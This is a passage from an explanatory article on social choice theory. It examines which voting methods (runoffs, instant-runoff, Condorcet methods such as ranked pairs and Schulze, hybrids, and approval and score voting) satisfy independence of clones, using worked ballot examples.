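In a two-round runoff, the two candidates with the most first places advance and all the others are eliminated at once. Suppose that among 100 voters a has 45 first places, b has 30 and c has 25. Candidates a and b advance, and a wins if at least six of c's supporters prefer a to b. If a gains a clone and the 45 first places split into 23 and 22, the top two are b and c, so neither clone reaches the second round. Under instant-runoff voting, the clone with 22 first places would be eliminated first and its votes would transfer to the other clone, which would then have all 45.

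The Coombs rule eliminates one candidate at a time, but it chooses the one with the most last places instead of the fewest first places. Tideman's profile with 48 voters shows that it fails. With all five candidates, the count runs as follows:

| Round | Last places | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x 16, v 15, z 9, y 8, w 0 | x |
| 2 | w 16, v 15, z 9, y 8 | w |
| 3 | v 31, z 9, y 8 | v |
| 4 | z 25, y 23 | z |

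Candidate y wins. In the first round, y has eight last places and its clone z has nine, so neither is eliminated. Without z, y has all 17, more than x (16) or v (15), so y is eliminated first and v goes on to win. This is teaming, because z's presence changes the winner from v to y.

Eliminating the candidate with the lowest Borda score, a method called Baldwin's rule, does not work either. Freeman and colleagues use four voters, of whom two vote abc, one bca and one cab. Candidate c has the lowest score and drops out, and a beats b by three votes to one. Then a gains a clone a', and the ballots become:

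- a, a', b, c
- a', a, b, c
- b, c, a, a'
- c, a, a', b

Now b and c tie for the lowest score. If b drops out first, a' drops out next, and a and c tie with two votes each. The outsider c, who could not win before, is now among the winners.

### The theorem of Freeman, Brill and Conitzer

Instant-runoff voting, the Coombs rule and Baldwin's rule are all runoff scoring rules, which repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the lowest score. Instant-runoff voting uses plurality scores, the Coombs rule uses veto scores and Baldwin's rule uses Borda scores. Freeman and colleagues prove that instant-runoff voting is the only reasonable runoff scoring rule that is independent of clones.

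Their proof treats the reverse order of elimination as a collective ranking of all the candidates. Independence of clones then requires that adding clones leave this ranking unchanged, if we count only the highest-placed clone.

The first part of the proof resembles the one for ordinary scoring rules. All the middle positions must earn the same points, because otherwise a clone could push one outsider below another and change which of them drops out. The points for first and last place cannot be negative, because clones would share the penalty and survive longer than a single candidate would, which is why the Coombs rule fails.

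A few odd rules remain. One gives points only for last places, so the candidate with the fewest last places drops out. Others reward both first and last places. Freeman and colleagues exclude these rules, leaving only instant-runoff voting, by adding the condition that if all voters submit the same ranking, that ranking must be among the results. Rules that reward last places fail this condition because a candidate whom every voter ranks last does not drop out first.

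The theorem covers only methods that eliminate one candidate at a time by adding up points for ballot positions, so it does not apply to the two-round runoff or methods based on head-to-head results. Freeman and colleagues describe another elimination method that passes. In each round, it runs a complete instant-runoff count on the reversed ballots to find the worst candidate, eliminates that candidate and starts again. They also leave open whether further runoff scoring rules would pass if only the winner mattered, as in Tideman's original conditions.

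### Allowing tied ranks

Delemazure and Peters extend the analysis to ballots on which voters may rank candidates equally. One rule for counting such a ballot divides the vote among all the candidates at the top, while the other gives each of them a full vote, as approval voting would. The London Mathematical Society and the John Muir Trust, a Scottish conservation charity, use the multi-seat version of the first rule.

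Dividing the vote makes the method fail independence of clones under the permissive definition, which allows a whole clone set to tie with an outsider. Suppose twelve voters rank a and b joint first and c last, four vote abc, and five vote cba. Candidate a has ten votes, b six and c five, so c drops out and b then beats a by eleven to ten. Now suppose candidate a has a clone, and every voter ranks the two equal. The twelve joint votes divide three ways, leaving the clones with six votes each, c with five and b with four. Candidate b drops out first, and one of the clones wins.

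With full votes, b has twelve votes whether or not the clone stands. Candidate c drops out first in both cases, and b beats a by 17 to 16. Delemazure and Peters prove that this version is always independent of clones. They also show that it is the only method in a broad class of elimination rules that combines this property with a form of majority rule. Under this form of majority rule, if more than half the voters rank some candidate at the top, possibly alongside others, the winner must be at the top of at least one of those ballots.

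### What instant-runoff voting gives up

Instant-runoff voting can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, as the nine-voter profile showed earlier, and gaining support can make a candidate lose. Both problems appear in the ballots from Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House of Representatives, which Graham-Squire and McCune analysed in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023). The candidates were two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, and a Democrat, Mary Peltola.

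| | Begich | Palin | Peltola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual first round | 53,810 | 58,974 | 75,799 |
| Actual final round | – | 86,044 | 91,277 |
| First round if 6,000 of Palin's voters had moved to Peltola | 53,810 | 52,974 | 81,799 |
| Final round in that case | 87,888 | – | 85,458 |

Too few voters ranked Begich first for him to reach the final round, which Peltola won. But the rankings show that Begich would have beaten Palin head to head by about 37,600 votes and Peltola by about 8,400, so he was the Condorcet winner.

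The last two rows show what would have happened if 6,000 people who ranked only Palin had ranked Peltola first and Palin second. Peltola would have lost the election despite the extra first-place votes. Palin would have been eliminated instead of Begich, and most of the ballots that passed from her to another candidate would have gone to him. Peltola won the actual election because she faced Palin in the final round, who was a weaker opponent than Begich.

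Palin was also a spoiler, since Begich would have won without her. The two Republicans were not clones, because 19,137 voters ranked Peltola between them, so this does not violate independence of clones.

Such results are uncommon. Graham-Squire and McCune examined 182 American elections in which no candidate had a majority of first-place votes. Instant-runoff voting failed to elect a Condorcet winner in two of them, the Alaska election for a seat in Congress and the Burlington election. In those two and a 2021 council election in Minneapolis, the winner could have lost by gaining support. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, which covers about 4,000 elections, finds that instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods almost always elect the same candidate.

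McCune and Wilson (2026) explain in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* that instant-runoff voting cannot elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head comparison, unless there are ties, because the final round is itself such a comparison. It can, however, elect the candidate with the lowest Borda score. In their example with 19 voters, six rank the candidates abc, eight bca, four cab and one cba. Candidate c drops out, and a beats b by ten votes to nine. The Borda scores are 23 for b, 18 for c and 16 for a. In most of their models of how people vote, instant-runoff voting elects the weakest of three candidates, by this or similar measures, at most 5% of the time.

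Changing the points used for elimination can fix instant-runoff voting's failure to always elect a Condorcet winner, but not its lack of monotonicity. Baldwin's rule always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, because such a candidate can never have the lowest Borda score, but it is not independent of clones. The mathematician John H. Smith proved in 1973 that no runoff scoring rule is monotone. Tideman called both faults of instant-runoff voting "serious shortcomings". He designed ranked pairs, which uses head-to-head margins instead of elimination, to avoid them while keeping the protection against clones.

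## Condorcet methods: why some pass and others fail

Condorcet methods all elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. They can differ only when no candidate beats every other, usually because of a majority cycle, so only these elections can make some methods pass independence of clones and others fail. Suppose there is a Condorcet winner both with and without a certain clone. If an outsider beats everyone in the full election, that outsider also beats everyone in the smaller one. If a clone beats everyone in the full election, then every clone beats every outsider, because clones have the same margins against outsiders, so the Condorcet winner of the smaller election is also a clone. Every Condorcet method therefore meets both conditions of the criterion in this case.

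However, cloning can create a cycle. If a Condorcet winner gains two clones, the three may beat one another in a loop. Each still beats every outsider, but there is no longer a Condorcet winner, so Condorcet consistency alone doesn't prevent a method from electing an outsider.

### Methods that add up results against all opponents

Copeland's method elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins. (If some pairs tie, it subtracts losses from wins.) In the cycle where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all three tie with one win each. Now replace c with three clones, c1, c2 and c3, who beat one another in a cycle of their own:

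| Candidate | Beats | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | 1 |
| b | c1, c2 and c3 | 3 |
| Each clone of c | a and one other clone | 2 |

Candidate b now wins alone. The three clones count as three wins for b and three losses for a, although voters' views of a, b and the c group have not changed. This is a partial form of crowding that ties make possible, since cloning c removes a from the tie but leaves b. The c group also drops out of the tie.

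Several Condorcet methods fail on Tideman's 48-voter profile, as the Borda count and the Coombs rule did. Its five candidates form a cycle of three groups. The clones v and w each beat x by 18 votes, x beats the clones y and z by 16 each, and y and z each beat v and w by 14. Candidate v beats w and y beats z, both by 2. Copeland's method elects y, which has three wins. If w leaves, x ties with y, and if z leaves instead, v ties with y.

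Kemeny's method scores every possible ranking of the candidates. The score is the sum of each candidate's margins over those ranked below, counting a margin as negative when the majority prefers the lower candidate. The top candidate in the highest-scoring ranking wins. According to Tideman, H. P. Young worked out that Condorcet himself had proposed this method in 1785, in a passage that had puzzled readers for two centuries.

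No order can respect all three links of the cycle, so on these ballots Kemeny's method gives up the link with the smallest total. Clones change the totals, because a win over two clones counts twice:

| Candidates standing | v, w over x | x over y, z | y, z over v, w | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 36 | 32 | 56 | y |
| Without w | 18 | 32 | 28 | x |
| Without w and z | 18 | 16 | 14 | v |

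Each group can win, depending on how many candidates the others nominate.

Black's method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the Borda winner. This example has no Condorcet winner with or without w, so Black's method fails as Borda does, electing y when w runs and x when w doesn't. Nanson's method repeatedly removes every candidate whose Borda score is below average. When all five candidates run, only y and z survive the first round, and y beats z. Without w, x and y survive, and x wins.

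### Minimax and three clones

Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, with an unbeaten candidate's worst defeat counted as zero. Only the worst defeat counts, so losing to two clones by 14 votes each is no worse than losing to one of them by 14. On the 48-voter profile, v and w tie, and one of them still wins if any single clone leaves.

The same holds for every pair of clones. As noted earlier, at least one of the two keeps the worst defeat that the original had alone. The outsiders' worst defeats do not change, because each outsider has the same margin against both clones. The same outsiders therefore win as before, and a clone wins exactly when the original would have won alone.

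With three clones, each can lose to another. These are the ballots behind Tideman's example with 27 voters, in which w, x and y are the clones:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 6 | wxyz |
| 5 | xywz |
| 4 | ywxz |
| 5 | zwxy |
| 4 | zxyw |
| 3 | zywx |

Fifteen voters rank z last and twelve rank z first, so each clone beats z by 3 votes. Among the clones, w beats x by 18 votes to 9, x beats y by 20 to 7, and y beats w by 16 to 11. The worst defeats are as follows:

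| Candidate | Worst defeat | Size |
|---|---|---|
| w | By y | 5 |
| x | By w | 9 |
| y | By x | 13 |
| z | By all three clones | 3 |

Minimax elects z, even though z loses every head-to-head contest. The group loses only when w, x and y all stand, because removing any one of them makes another the Condorcet winner: x wins without w, y wins without x, and w wins without y.

Young's method fails on the same ballots. It elects the candidate who becomes the Condorcet winner after the fewest ballots are removed. Candidate z needs 4 ballots removed, which leaves 12 supporters against 11 of the 15 opposing voters, while w needs 6 removed.

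### Ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle

Three other methods elect w on these ballots. Each uses chains of wins, in which one candidate beats a second, who beats a third, and so on.

Ranked pairs builds a ranking of the candidates from the largest wins:

1. List all head-to-head wins from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Go down the list and lock in each win, unless it would close a cycle with wins already locked in. In that case, ignore it.
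3. Elect the candidate whom nobody beats in the locked-in wins.

In the example, the method locks in x over y (13) and w over x (9). It ignores y over w (5), because the first two wins already place w above y. It then locks in the three wins over z (3 each), and the final ranking is wxyz.

The Schulze method, which Markus Schulze introduced and some writers call Beat Path, measures the strength of a chain by its smallest margin. For each pair of candidates, it compares the strongest chain from one to the other with the strongest chain back. A candidate wins if nobody has a stronger chain to that candidate than the candidate has in return. The strongest chains in the example are:

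| From | To w | To x | To y | To z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | – | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| x | 5 | – | 13 | 3 |
| y | 5 | 5 | – | 3 |
| z | None | None | None | – |

The chain from w to y runs through x, with links of 9 and 13, so its strength is 9. The strongest chain from y to w is y's direct win, with a strength of 5. Candidate w ranks ahead of all three rivals.

Split Cycle, which Holliday and Pacuit propose, identifies the smallest win in every majority cycle. It then discards all of these wins at once and elects whoever has no defeats left. The only cycle here is among the clones, and its smallest win is y's over w. Discarding that win leaves w as the only undefeated candidate.

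If w leaves the election, all three methods elect its clone x, which Tideman's conditions allow. Composition consistency covers whether a method chose the right clone.

These methods use the cycle of 5, 9 and 13 only to decide among the clones w, x and y. Minimax also uses it to compare the clones with z, so their losses to one another make each of them score worse than z, even though they all beat z. Tideman concludes that, in general, the size of the wins in a cycle among clones must not affect whether a clone or an outsider wins.

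Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025) explain the difference another way in *The River Method*. They call a candidate immune if every defeat can be answered by a chain of majority wins leading from that candidate back to the one who beat it, with each win at least as large as the defeat. For example, a majority prefers y to w, but a larger majority prefers w to x, and an even larger one prefers x to y, so w's defeat is answered. Split Cycle elects exactly the immune candidates, and ranked pairs and Schulze always choose among them. Candidate z's defeats are small, but none can be answered because z beats nobody.

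### Partial repairs of minimax

An obvious repair is to apply minimax only to members of the Smith set. In the example, that excludes z and elects w. Tideman shows that it does not work in general, using another profile with 27 voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 7 | vwxyz |
| 3 | zyvwx |
| 6 | yzwxv |
| 3 | wxvzy |
| 5 | zxvwy |
| 3 | yxvwz |

Here v, w and x are clones, and they beat one another in a cycle with margins of 7, 9 and 11. Each clone beats y by 3, y beats z by 5, and z beats each clone by 1, so all five candidates are in the Smith set. Minimax elects y, whose worst defeat is by 3, because every clone loses to another clone by at least 7. If v withdraws, w no longer loses to a clone. Its worst defeat is then its 1-vote loss to z, so it wins.

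Ranked pairs avoids this failure. It locks in w over x and v over w, ignores x over v, and locks in y over z. It then locks in the clones' wins over y, so it ignores z's wins over the clones because they would create a cycle. Candidate v wins, and if v is removed, w wins.

Tideman also considers searching the ballots for clone sets before the count, holding a contest within each set, and keeping only its winner. Any method could then choose among the remaining candidates. He finds this unsatisfying because the check for clones is all-or-nothing. Very small changes in the shares of voters casting each ballot could change its outcome, which would leave what he calls "ragged edges" between the sets of ballots that elect different candidates. Even in a large electorate, one voter who ranked an outsider between two clones would be enough to stop their set from qualifying.

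### Why clones do not affect the strength of chains

Schulze and Split Cycle pass because extra clones can never strengthen a chain to or from an outsider. Suppose outsider a beats clone c1 by 8, c1 beats clone c2 by 3, and c2 beats outsider b by 6. This chain from a to b has a strength of 3, its weakest link. But because c1 and c2 are clones, c1 also beats b by 6, so the shorter chain from a to c1 to b has a strength of 6. Skipping c2 removes a link and leaves the other margins unchanged, so it cannot weaken the chain.

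The same step works for longer chains. If a chain enters the clone set several times, we can replace everything from its first entry to its last exit with a single clone, and the result is at least as strong as the original. The strongest chain between two outsiders therefore has the same strength whether one clone runs or several. Likewise, the strongest chain from a clone to a given outsider has the same strength for every clone, as does the strongest chain from that outsider to a clone.

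Under the Schulze method, each outsider therefore comes out ahead of all the clones or none of them, and comparisons between outsiders do not change. Schulze's comparisons never form a cycle, so at least one clone has no other clone ahead of it. Some clone thus wins exactly when no outsider comes out ahead of the group.

Holliday and Pacuit prove that Split Cycle is independent of clones by applying this shortening argument to cycles instead of chains. Split Cycle's remaining defeats cannot form a cycle either, because the method would have discarded the smallest win in it.

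For ranked pairs, Tideman's proof shows that clones end up next to each other in the final ranking unless certain ties occur. If a ranking has outsiders between two clones, one of those outsiders has the result with the largest margin against the clones. If the clones beat that outsider, we can move the lower clone up to join the higher one, and if they lose, we can move the higher one down. The new ranking agrees with a larger win than any it newly contradicts, so the procedure would not have produced the old one. Once the clones form a block, the procedure ranks outsiders relative to it as it would relative to a single candidate.

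### River and the differences between these methods

These methods can elect different candidates, and independence of clones is not enough to choose between them. River, which Jobst Heitzig first described on a mailing list in 2004, goes through the same list of wins as ranked pairs but keeps fewer of them. It skips any win that would complete a cycle with the wins already kept, and any win over a candidate who already has a loss among them.

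The table shows the six pairwise wins among four candidates. Any list of even margins can come from some set of ballots, so this case can occur.

| Win | Margin | Ranked pairs | River | Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d over b | 12 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| d over c | 10 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| a over b | 8 | Keeps | Skips, since b has already lost | Keeps |
| b over c | 6 | Keeps | Skips, since c has already lost | Keeps |
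| c over a | 4 | Skips, since it closes a cycle | Keeps | Discards |
| a over d | 2 | Keeps | Skips, since it closes a cycle | Discards |
| Winner | | a | d | a and d tie |

The Schulze method also elects d. The chain from d to a through c has a strength of 4, while a beats d directly by a margin of only 2.

River produces a simpler diagram than ranked pairs. It keeps exactly one defeat for every candidate except the winner, so an election with m candidates leaves m − 1 wins, arranged as a tree with the winner at the top. Ranked pairs can keep a win for every pair of candidates. Döring and colleagues compare the two methods on the 2004 results of baseball's American League, treating its 14 teams as candidates. River's diagram has 13 links, while the ranked pairs diagram contains nearly every result in the league, including the 9, 12 and 13 defeats of three weak teams.

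The tree also makes the winner easier to justify. A single route leads down from the winner to each rival, and if a rival beat the winner head-to-head, that route shows why the winner still wins. Finding such a route in a large ranked pairs diagram can require a computer. Döring and colleagues state that River is independent of clones. They also prove that, unlike with the other three methods, adding a candidate whom all voters rank below some existing candidate never changes the River winner.

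Holliday and Pacuit prefer Split Cycle because they think a defeat should be direct. In the table, a majority prefers a to d, yet Schulze and River elect d and reject a. They argue that a losing candidate's supporters would struggle to accept such a result, and that Split Cycle also prevents some spoiler effects that do not involve clones. Split Cycle produces more ties, however. In their simulations with seven candidates and up to a few thousand voters, it produced several winners in about 1% more profiles than Schulze did. The extra ties hardly matter for a club, but a public election needs a tiebreaker that voters will trust, and Split Cycle would use it more often.

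### Equal margins in ranked pairs

Ranked pairs needs a rule for wins of equal size, because the order in which it considers them can change the result. Tideman's original rule counts a candidate as a winner if they come first under at least one possible order. The same convention makes instant-runoff voting, but not ranked pairs, fully independent of clones.

In the counterexample that Zavist and Tideman found, the candidates are a, b, b', c, d, e and f, of whom b and b' are clones. Ten wins have a margin of 3:

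- a, b, b' and c each beat d
- d beats e
- e beats b and b'
- b and b' each beat f
- f beats a

All the other wins have a margin of 1. Among them, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

Candidate a can win only if the method ignores a's defeats by f and c, which is possible when both clones stand. If the method first locks in the chain from a to d to e to b' to f, then f's win over a would close a cycle. If it also locks in b over d before it reaches e over b, then b stays near the top of the ranking. The method can then lock in a over b and b over c before it reaches c over a, which would close another cycle, so a finishes first.

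This works only because the two clones are far apart in the ranking, with b' below e and b above d. Without b', b has to both block f's win over a and protect a from c. The only chain that can block f's win now runs through b, which puts b below d. Candidate c is above d, since nobody beats c by enough to prevent it. This puts b below c as well, where it can no longer protect a from c, so a cannot win under any order of the ties.

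Zavist and Tideman's repair uses one voter's ballot to put equal wins in order. Pairs that contain this voter's favourite come first, then the remaining pairs that contain the second choice, and so on. Within each group, the ballot orders the pairs by their other member. The ballot also determines which candidate counts as the winner of a pair whose margin is zero. Because the voter ranks clones together, the method considers an outsider's results against them in a matching order, and it can never place the outsider between two clones. If the chosen ballot in the example ranks the candidates d, e, b, b', f, a, c, then b wins with or without b'.

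The repair violates anonymity, because the result can depend on which voter breaks the ties. Drawing that voter at random treats voters equally, but chance can decide the election. Holliday and Pacuit report another solution, which Tideman suggested to them. It runs the repaired method once with each voter as the tie-breaker and counts as a winner anyone who wins at least one run. This also treats voters equally, and it is independent of clones because each run is independent of clones, but it may still declare a tie.

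This solution requires at most one count per voter. The original rule can require much more computation, since the ten equal wins in the example can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Shortcuts avoid checking every order, but Holliday and Pacuit still found the winners so hard to compute that they could test ranked pairs only with six or seven candidates and 55 or 101 voters. Two margins are rarely equal in an election with many voters, so the problem mostly affects committees and small clubs.

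### The Smith set and hybrids with instant-runoff voting

We can also treat the Smith set as a voting method by declaring all its members winners. This method is independent of clones because the Smith set never contains an outsider along with some but not all of the clones. If it did, the outsiders in the set would beat the clones left out, and therefore all the clones. Those outsiders would then form a smaller group that beats everyone outside it, but the Smith set is by definition the smallest such group.

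Three possibilities remain: the Smith set contains none of the clones, all of them along with some non-clones, or only clones. Removing one clone does not change which case applies, so the same non-clones win, and the clones still include a winner if and only if they did before.

The Schwartz set can be slightly narrower than the Smith set when there are head-to-head ties. It combines the smallest groups whose members are not beaten by anyone outside the group. If a beats b and c ties with both, the Smith set contains all three, while the Schwartz set contains only a and c. Tideman shows that the Schwartz set is also independent of clones.

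Both sets leave every cycle at the top as a tie. In the twelve-voter cycle from earlier, where the margins are 4, 6 and 2, they elect all three of a, b and c, and one extra ballot cannot break the tie because it cannot reverse any of the three wins. Tideman calls the Schwartz rule "only half a voting rule" for this reason. The sets can also include a candidate whom every voter ranks below another. If a in that cycle gains a clone whom everyone ranks just below a, the clone also beats b, so it belongs to both sets.

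One way to finish the job is to combine the Smith set or the search for a Condorcet winner with instant-runoff voting. Four such hybrids appear in the work of Green-Armytage, in *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections*:

- Woodall's method runs a complete instant-runoff count and elects the member of the Smith set who lasts longest.
- Benham's method eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places until one of those remaining beats all the others.
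- Smith-AV removes everyone outside the Smith set and then holds an instant-runoff count.
- Tideman's method removes everyone outside the Smith set, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, works out the Smith set again and repeats both steps until one candidate is left.

The hybrids usually elect the same candidate, but not always. If six voters cast the ballot dabc, five bcad and four cabd, the Smith set is a, b and c. Woodall's and Benham's methods eliminate a first, because it has no first places while d is in the race, and then elect b. Smith-AV and Tideman's method remove d at the start, leaving a with six first places, and elect a.

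All four methods are independent of clones, apart from ties. The first step of Smith-AV removes all of the clones, none of them, or all of the outsiders, and the instant-runoff count that follows is itself independent of clones. The same reasoning applies to each round of Tideman's method. Woodall's method is independent of clones because an instant-runoff count eliminates the outsiders in the same order however many clones stand, and the last remaining clone outlasts the same outsiders.

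The argument for Benham's method needs one more step because the clones may all beat the remaining outsiders but form a cycle among themselves, in which case the eliminations continue. No outsider can become the Condorcet winner while a clone remains, and once only one clone is left, it beats every other remaining candidate and wins.

A simpler hybrid fails. Tideman mentions a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise runs an ordinary instant-runoff count. Suppose 100 voters cast these ballots:

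| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 40 | a, c1, c2, c3, b |
| 35 | b, c2, c3, c1, a |
| 25 | c3, c1, c2, a, b |

Each clone beats a by 60 votes to 40 and b by 65 to 35, but c1 beats c2, c2 beats c3 and c3 beats c1. There is no Condorcet winner, so the instant-runoff count begins. Candidates c1 and c2 have no first-place votes and are eliminated, c3 is eliminated next with 25, and a then beats b. If c1 had not stood, c2 would have beaten everyone and won. The rule checks for a Condorcet winner only once, before any clone has been eliminated and the cycle broken. Benham's method checks again after each elimination, so it elects a clone.

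Like instant-runoff voting, the four successful hybrids fail monotonicity. Green-Armytage gives an example in which seven voters cast the ballot abc, ten bca and six cab. Candidate c drops out and a wins. If two of the bca voters move b down and vote cba, a drops out first and b wins. Ranked pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle and River are all monotone, so a group that wants both monotonicity and independence of clones has a reason to prefer them.

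### How much the failures of minimax matter

Tideman wrote that minimax may be a better choice than his own method, ranked pairs, for all but the most sophisticated electorates, because it is easier to explain and gives up only a little protection against clones. Minimax fails only when at least three clones beat one another in a cycle. Even then, he found, it fails only if the clones also belong to a larger cycle with outsiders or beat an outsider by less than the smallest win in their own cycle. He judged that such events have "extremely low probabilities".

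The condition about margins is fairly easy to meet. In a close two-party contest, one party may lead by a fraction of a percent, and almost any cycle among three of its candidates would contain larger wins than that. Failures are therefore rare mainly because three similar candidates rarely beat one another in a cycle.

People who run such elections seem to share Tideman's view. The Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS), a website that had hosted more than 15,000 polls by 2021, offers six ways of resolving cycles and uses a version of minimax by default. According to CIVS's *The Marquis de Condorcet*, cycles involving the top candidate do not seem to happen often, and the choice of method rarely affects who wins. This is an impression from experience with polls that may not resemble a contested public election.

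Green-Armytage's simulations point the same way. He placed 99 voters and 15 candidates at random in a space with four dimensions and assumed that people prefer whoever is nearest. He then checked how often a losing candidate could withdraw and so produce a winner whom that candidate liked better:

| Method | Share of elections |
|---|---|
| Minimax | 1.3% |
| Schulze | 1.3% |
| Ranked pairs | 1.4% |
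| The four hybrids | 2.5% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 29.8% |
| Plurality | 54.6% |

Minimax did as well as the two methods that pass the clone test, and far better than instant-runoff voting, which also passes it. The simulation covers all losing candidates, most of whom are not clones, so it measures sensitivity to who stands more broadly. It also places candidates at random, which makes it weak evidence of how often strategic recruitment would succeed. A party that could predict how voters would rank its opponents might try to recruit candidates who would form a cycle. But it would need three candidates whom every voter ranks together and who beat one another in a cycle by large majorities, which is much harder than finding a candidate like Charlotte to split a plurality vote.

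## Approval, score and STAR voting

Score voting elects the candidate with the highest total rating. Approval voting does the same with only two grades, so the candidate with the most approvals wins. STAR voting uses the totals to pick two finalists and then holds a runoff between them. A definition of clones based on rankings does not settle whether these methods satisfy independence of clones, because a rated ballot also records how far apart a voter rates two candidates.

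### Two ways to define clones on rated ballots

In the earlier example, two voters grade the Oregon candidates. Both place Zimmerman next to Dunne, so these two candidates could be clones under Tideman's definition, even though one voter considers Dunne almost as bad as Martin.

One response is to count only exact copies as clones, meaning candidates whom each voter rates equally. The alternative is to keep the ranking-based definition, which accepts any candidates who are adjacent on every ballot, however far apart their ratings are.

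Electowiki describes the choice as controversial. Warren D. Smith, a mathematician who advocates score voting, argues that voters must have far weaker preferences among clones than between clones and other candidates. He lets the difference between clones' ratings shrink towards zero, so that clones become exact copies in the limit.

Smith's position fits the original reason for the criterion. Tideman used adjacency as a sign that voters see candidates as close, and a rating measures closeness directly. However, a definition that requires equal ratings excludes many of the cases people worry about. Charlotte could take votes from her friend Michelle because Charlotte's eleven supporters preferred her to Michelle, perhaps strongly.

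The results under each definition are as follows, if voters' ratings of the existing candidates stay the same when a clone enters:

| Method | Exact copies | Adjacent candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Passes | Fails, if voters' underlying preferences define adjacency |
| Score | Passes | Fails |
| Majority judgment | Passes | Fails |
| STAR | Fails | Fails |

### Approval voting

Tideman noted that approval voting does not use rankings, so his definition of clones does not apply to it directly. He considered "perfect clones", whom every voter would rank as equal if asked. Anyone who approves one should approve them all, so they receive the same number of approvals, and adding another does not change whether one of them wins.

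As with rankings, an equal lottery among tied candidates would favour the side with more copies, so Tideman adapts his random-ballot remedy. He puts the voters in random order and finds the first who approves some of the tied candidates but not others. He eliminates the tied candidates whom that voter does not approve, then continues down the list. If several candidates remain at the end, no voter has distinguished between them, so an equal lottery can safely choose the winner.

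Delemazure, Faliszewski and colleagues (2026) keep this idea in *Detecting Approximate Clones under Approval Voting*, defining perfect clones as candidates approved by exactly the same voters. They expect to see almost none except in special cases, such as elections with very few voters.

Under the permissive definition of Camps and colleagues, which lets an outsider tie with a whole clone set, a voter still cannot give two clones different grades. An approval ballot has only two grades, so if a voter approves A but not A', any third candidate ties with one of them and not the other, which means A and A' are not clones.

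Dividing one vote equally among the candidates a voter approves fails even this narrow test, because adding a copy of an approved candidate makes each share smaller, as it did for instant-runoff voting with tied ranks. Ordinary approval voting avoids this problem because approving a second candidate does not reduce the vote given to the first.

In *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences*, Brandl and Peters (2022) use independence of clones as one of several conditions that single out approval voting. They give eight sets of conditions that only approval voting satisfies. All eight include consistency, the condition on combining two groups of voters that Goto also uses to single out plurality. The results assume that each voter divides the candidates into two classes and is indifferent within each class.

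Approval voting can fail independence of clones when voters' preferences are finer than approve or disapprove. Tideman supposes that every child in the school election approves only their first choice. He then wins, as under plurality, although the two girls are clones in the children's underlying rankings. This failure depends on how the children use their ballots. If two of Charlotte's supporters also approved Michelle, Michelle would beat Tideman by 14 to 13.

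Green-Armytage reaches the same verdict in *Voting methods* (2005) by a general procedure. He replaces "ranks" with "prefers" in each criterion and assumes that voters are sincere, so nobody who approves a candidate withholds approval from another they like at least as much. Approval and score voting then fail independence of clones, but pass a modified version in which every voter must rate the clones equally. He admits he is not entirely convinced by his definition of sincerity, but the alternative is to ignore preferences that the ballot cannot express, which would let even plurality pass almost every test.

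The assumption of two classes also hides the question of where voters draw the line. A reviewer of *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences* illustrates this with five voters:

| Candidate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Good | Good |
| B | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Good | Very good |

A wins by five approvals to four if voters approve everyone who is at least acceptable, but B wins by three to two if they approve only those who are at least good. The reviewer therefore calls the outcomes arbitrary. For independence of clones, it matters even more whether voters change their threshold for approval when a new candidate enters.

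### Score voting when ratings stay fixed

Under score voting, an exact copy of a candidate gets the same total as the original and leaves every other total unchanged. The winners therefore stay the same, except that the copy joins them if the original was a winner. Ties for first place need to be broken by a procedure like Tideman's, in which each voter in turn keeps only the remaining candidates they rate highest.

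Adjacent candidates are another matter. In this example with five voters, everyone gives A' a 4:

| Voters | A | A' | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 20 | 15 |

Without A', B wins by 15 points to 13. With A', one of the clones wins instead, although no voter rates B between A and A', so this is teaming by the definition used for rankings.

This result differs from teaming under Borda, where adding a weak clone makes the original win. Here A still has 13 points and trails B, and A' wins because three voters consider A' much better than A. Few people would call this perverse, and there seems to be little reason for a method based on ratings to ignore the difference.

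As long as ratings stay fixed, adding a candidate doesn't change the other candidates' totals. The new candidate can therefore change the result only by having the highest total or tying for it, so vote splitting and crowding are impossible.

Small differences can still decide a close election. Suppose the three supporters of B give A' a 2 instead of a 4, and the other two voters give A' a 5. Then no voter rates A and A' more than one point apart, but A' has 16 points and beats B. Smith's definition excludes such cases by making the differences as small as necessary, which is impossible on a ballot with six whole-number grades.

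### When voters adjust their ratings

So far, we have assumed that voters rate each candidate without regard to who else is running. Plurality is the clearest example of why this assumption matters. If Charlotte withdrew and her eleven supporters left their ballots blank, Tideman would still beat Michelle by 13 votes to 12. Plurality would pass independence of clones if voters always did this, but nobody defends it this way, because most of the eleven would vote for someone else.

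Fixed ratings are more plausible than fixed votes, since a 3 can mean the same thing whoever is standing. But many voters give their favourite the top rating and their least favourite the bottom one. Suppose 55 voters prefer A to B and 45 prefer B to A, and all of them rate their preferred candidate 5 and the other 0. A wins by 275 points to 225. Then A' enters and the majority divides:

| Voters | A | A' | B |
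|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 27 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 167 | 163 | 225 |

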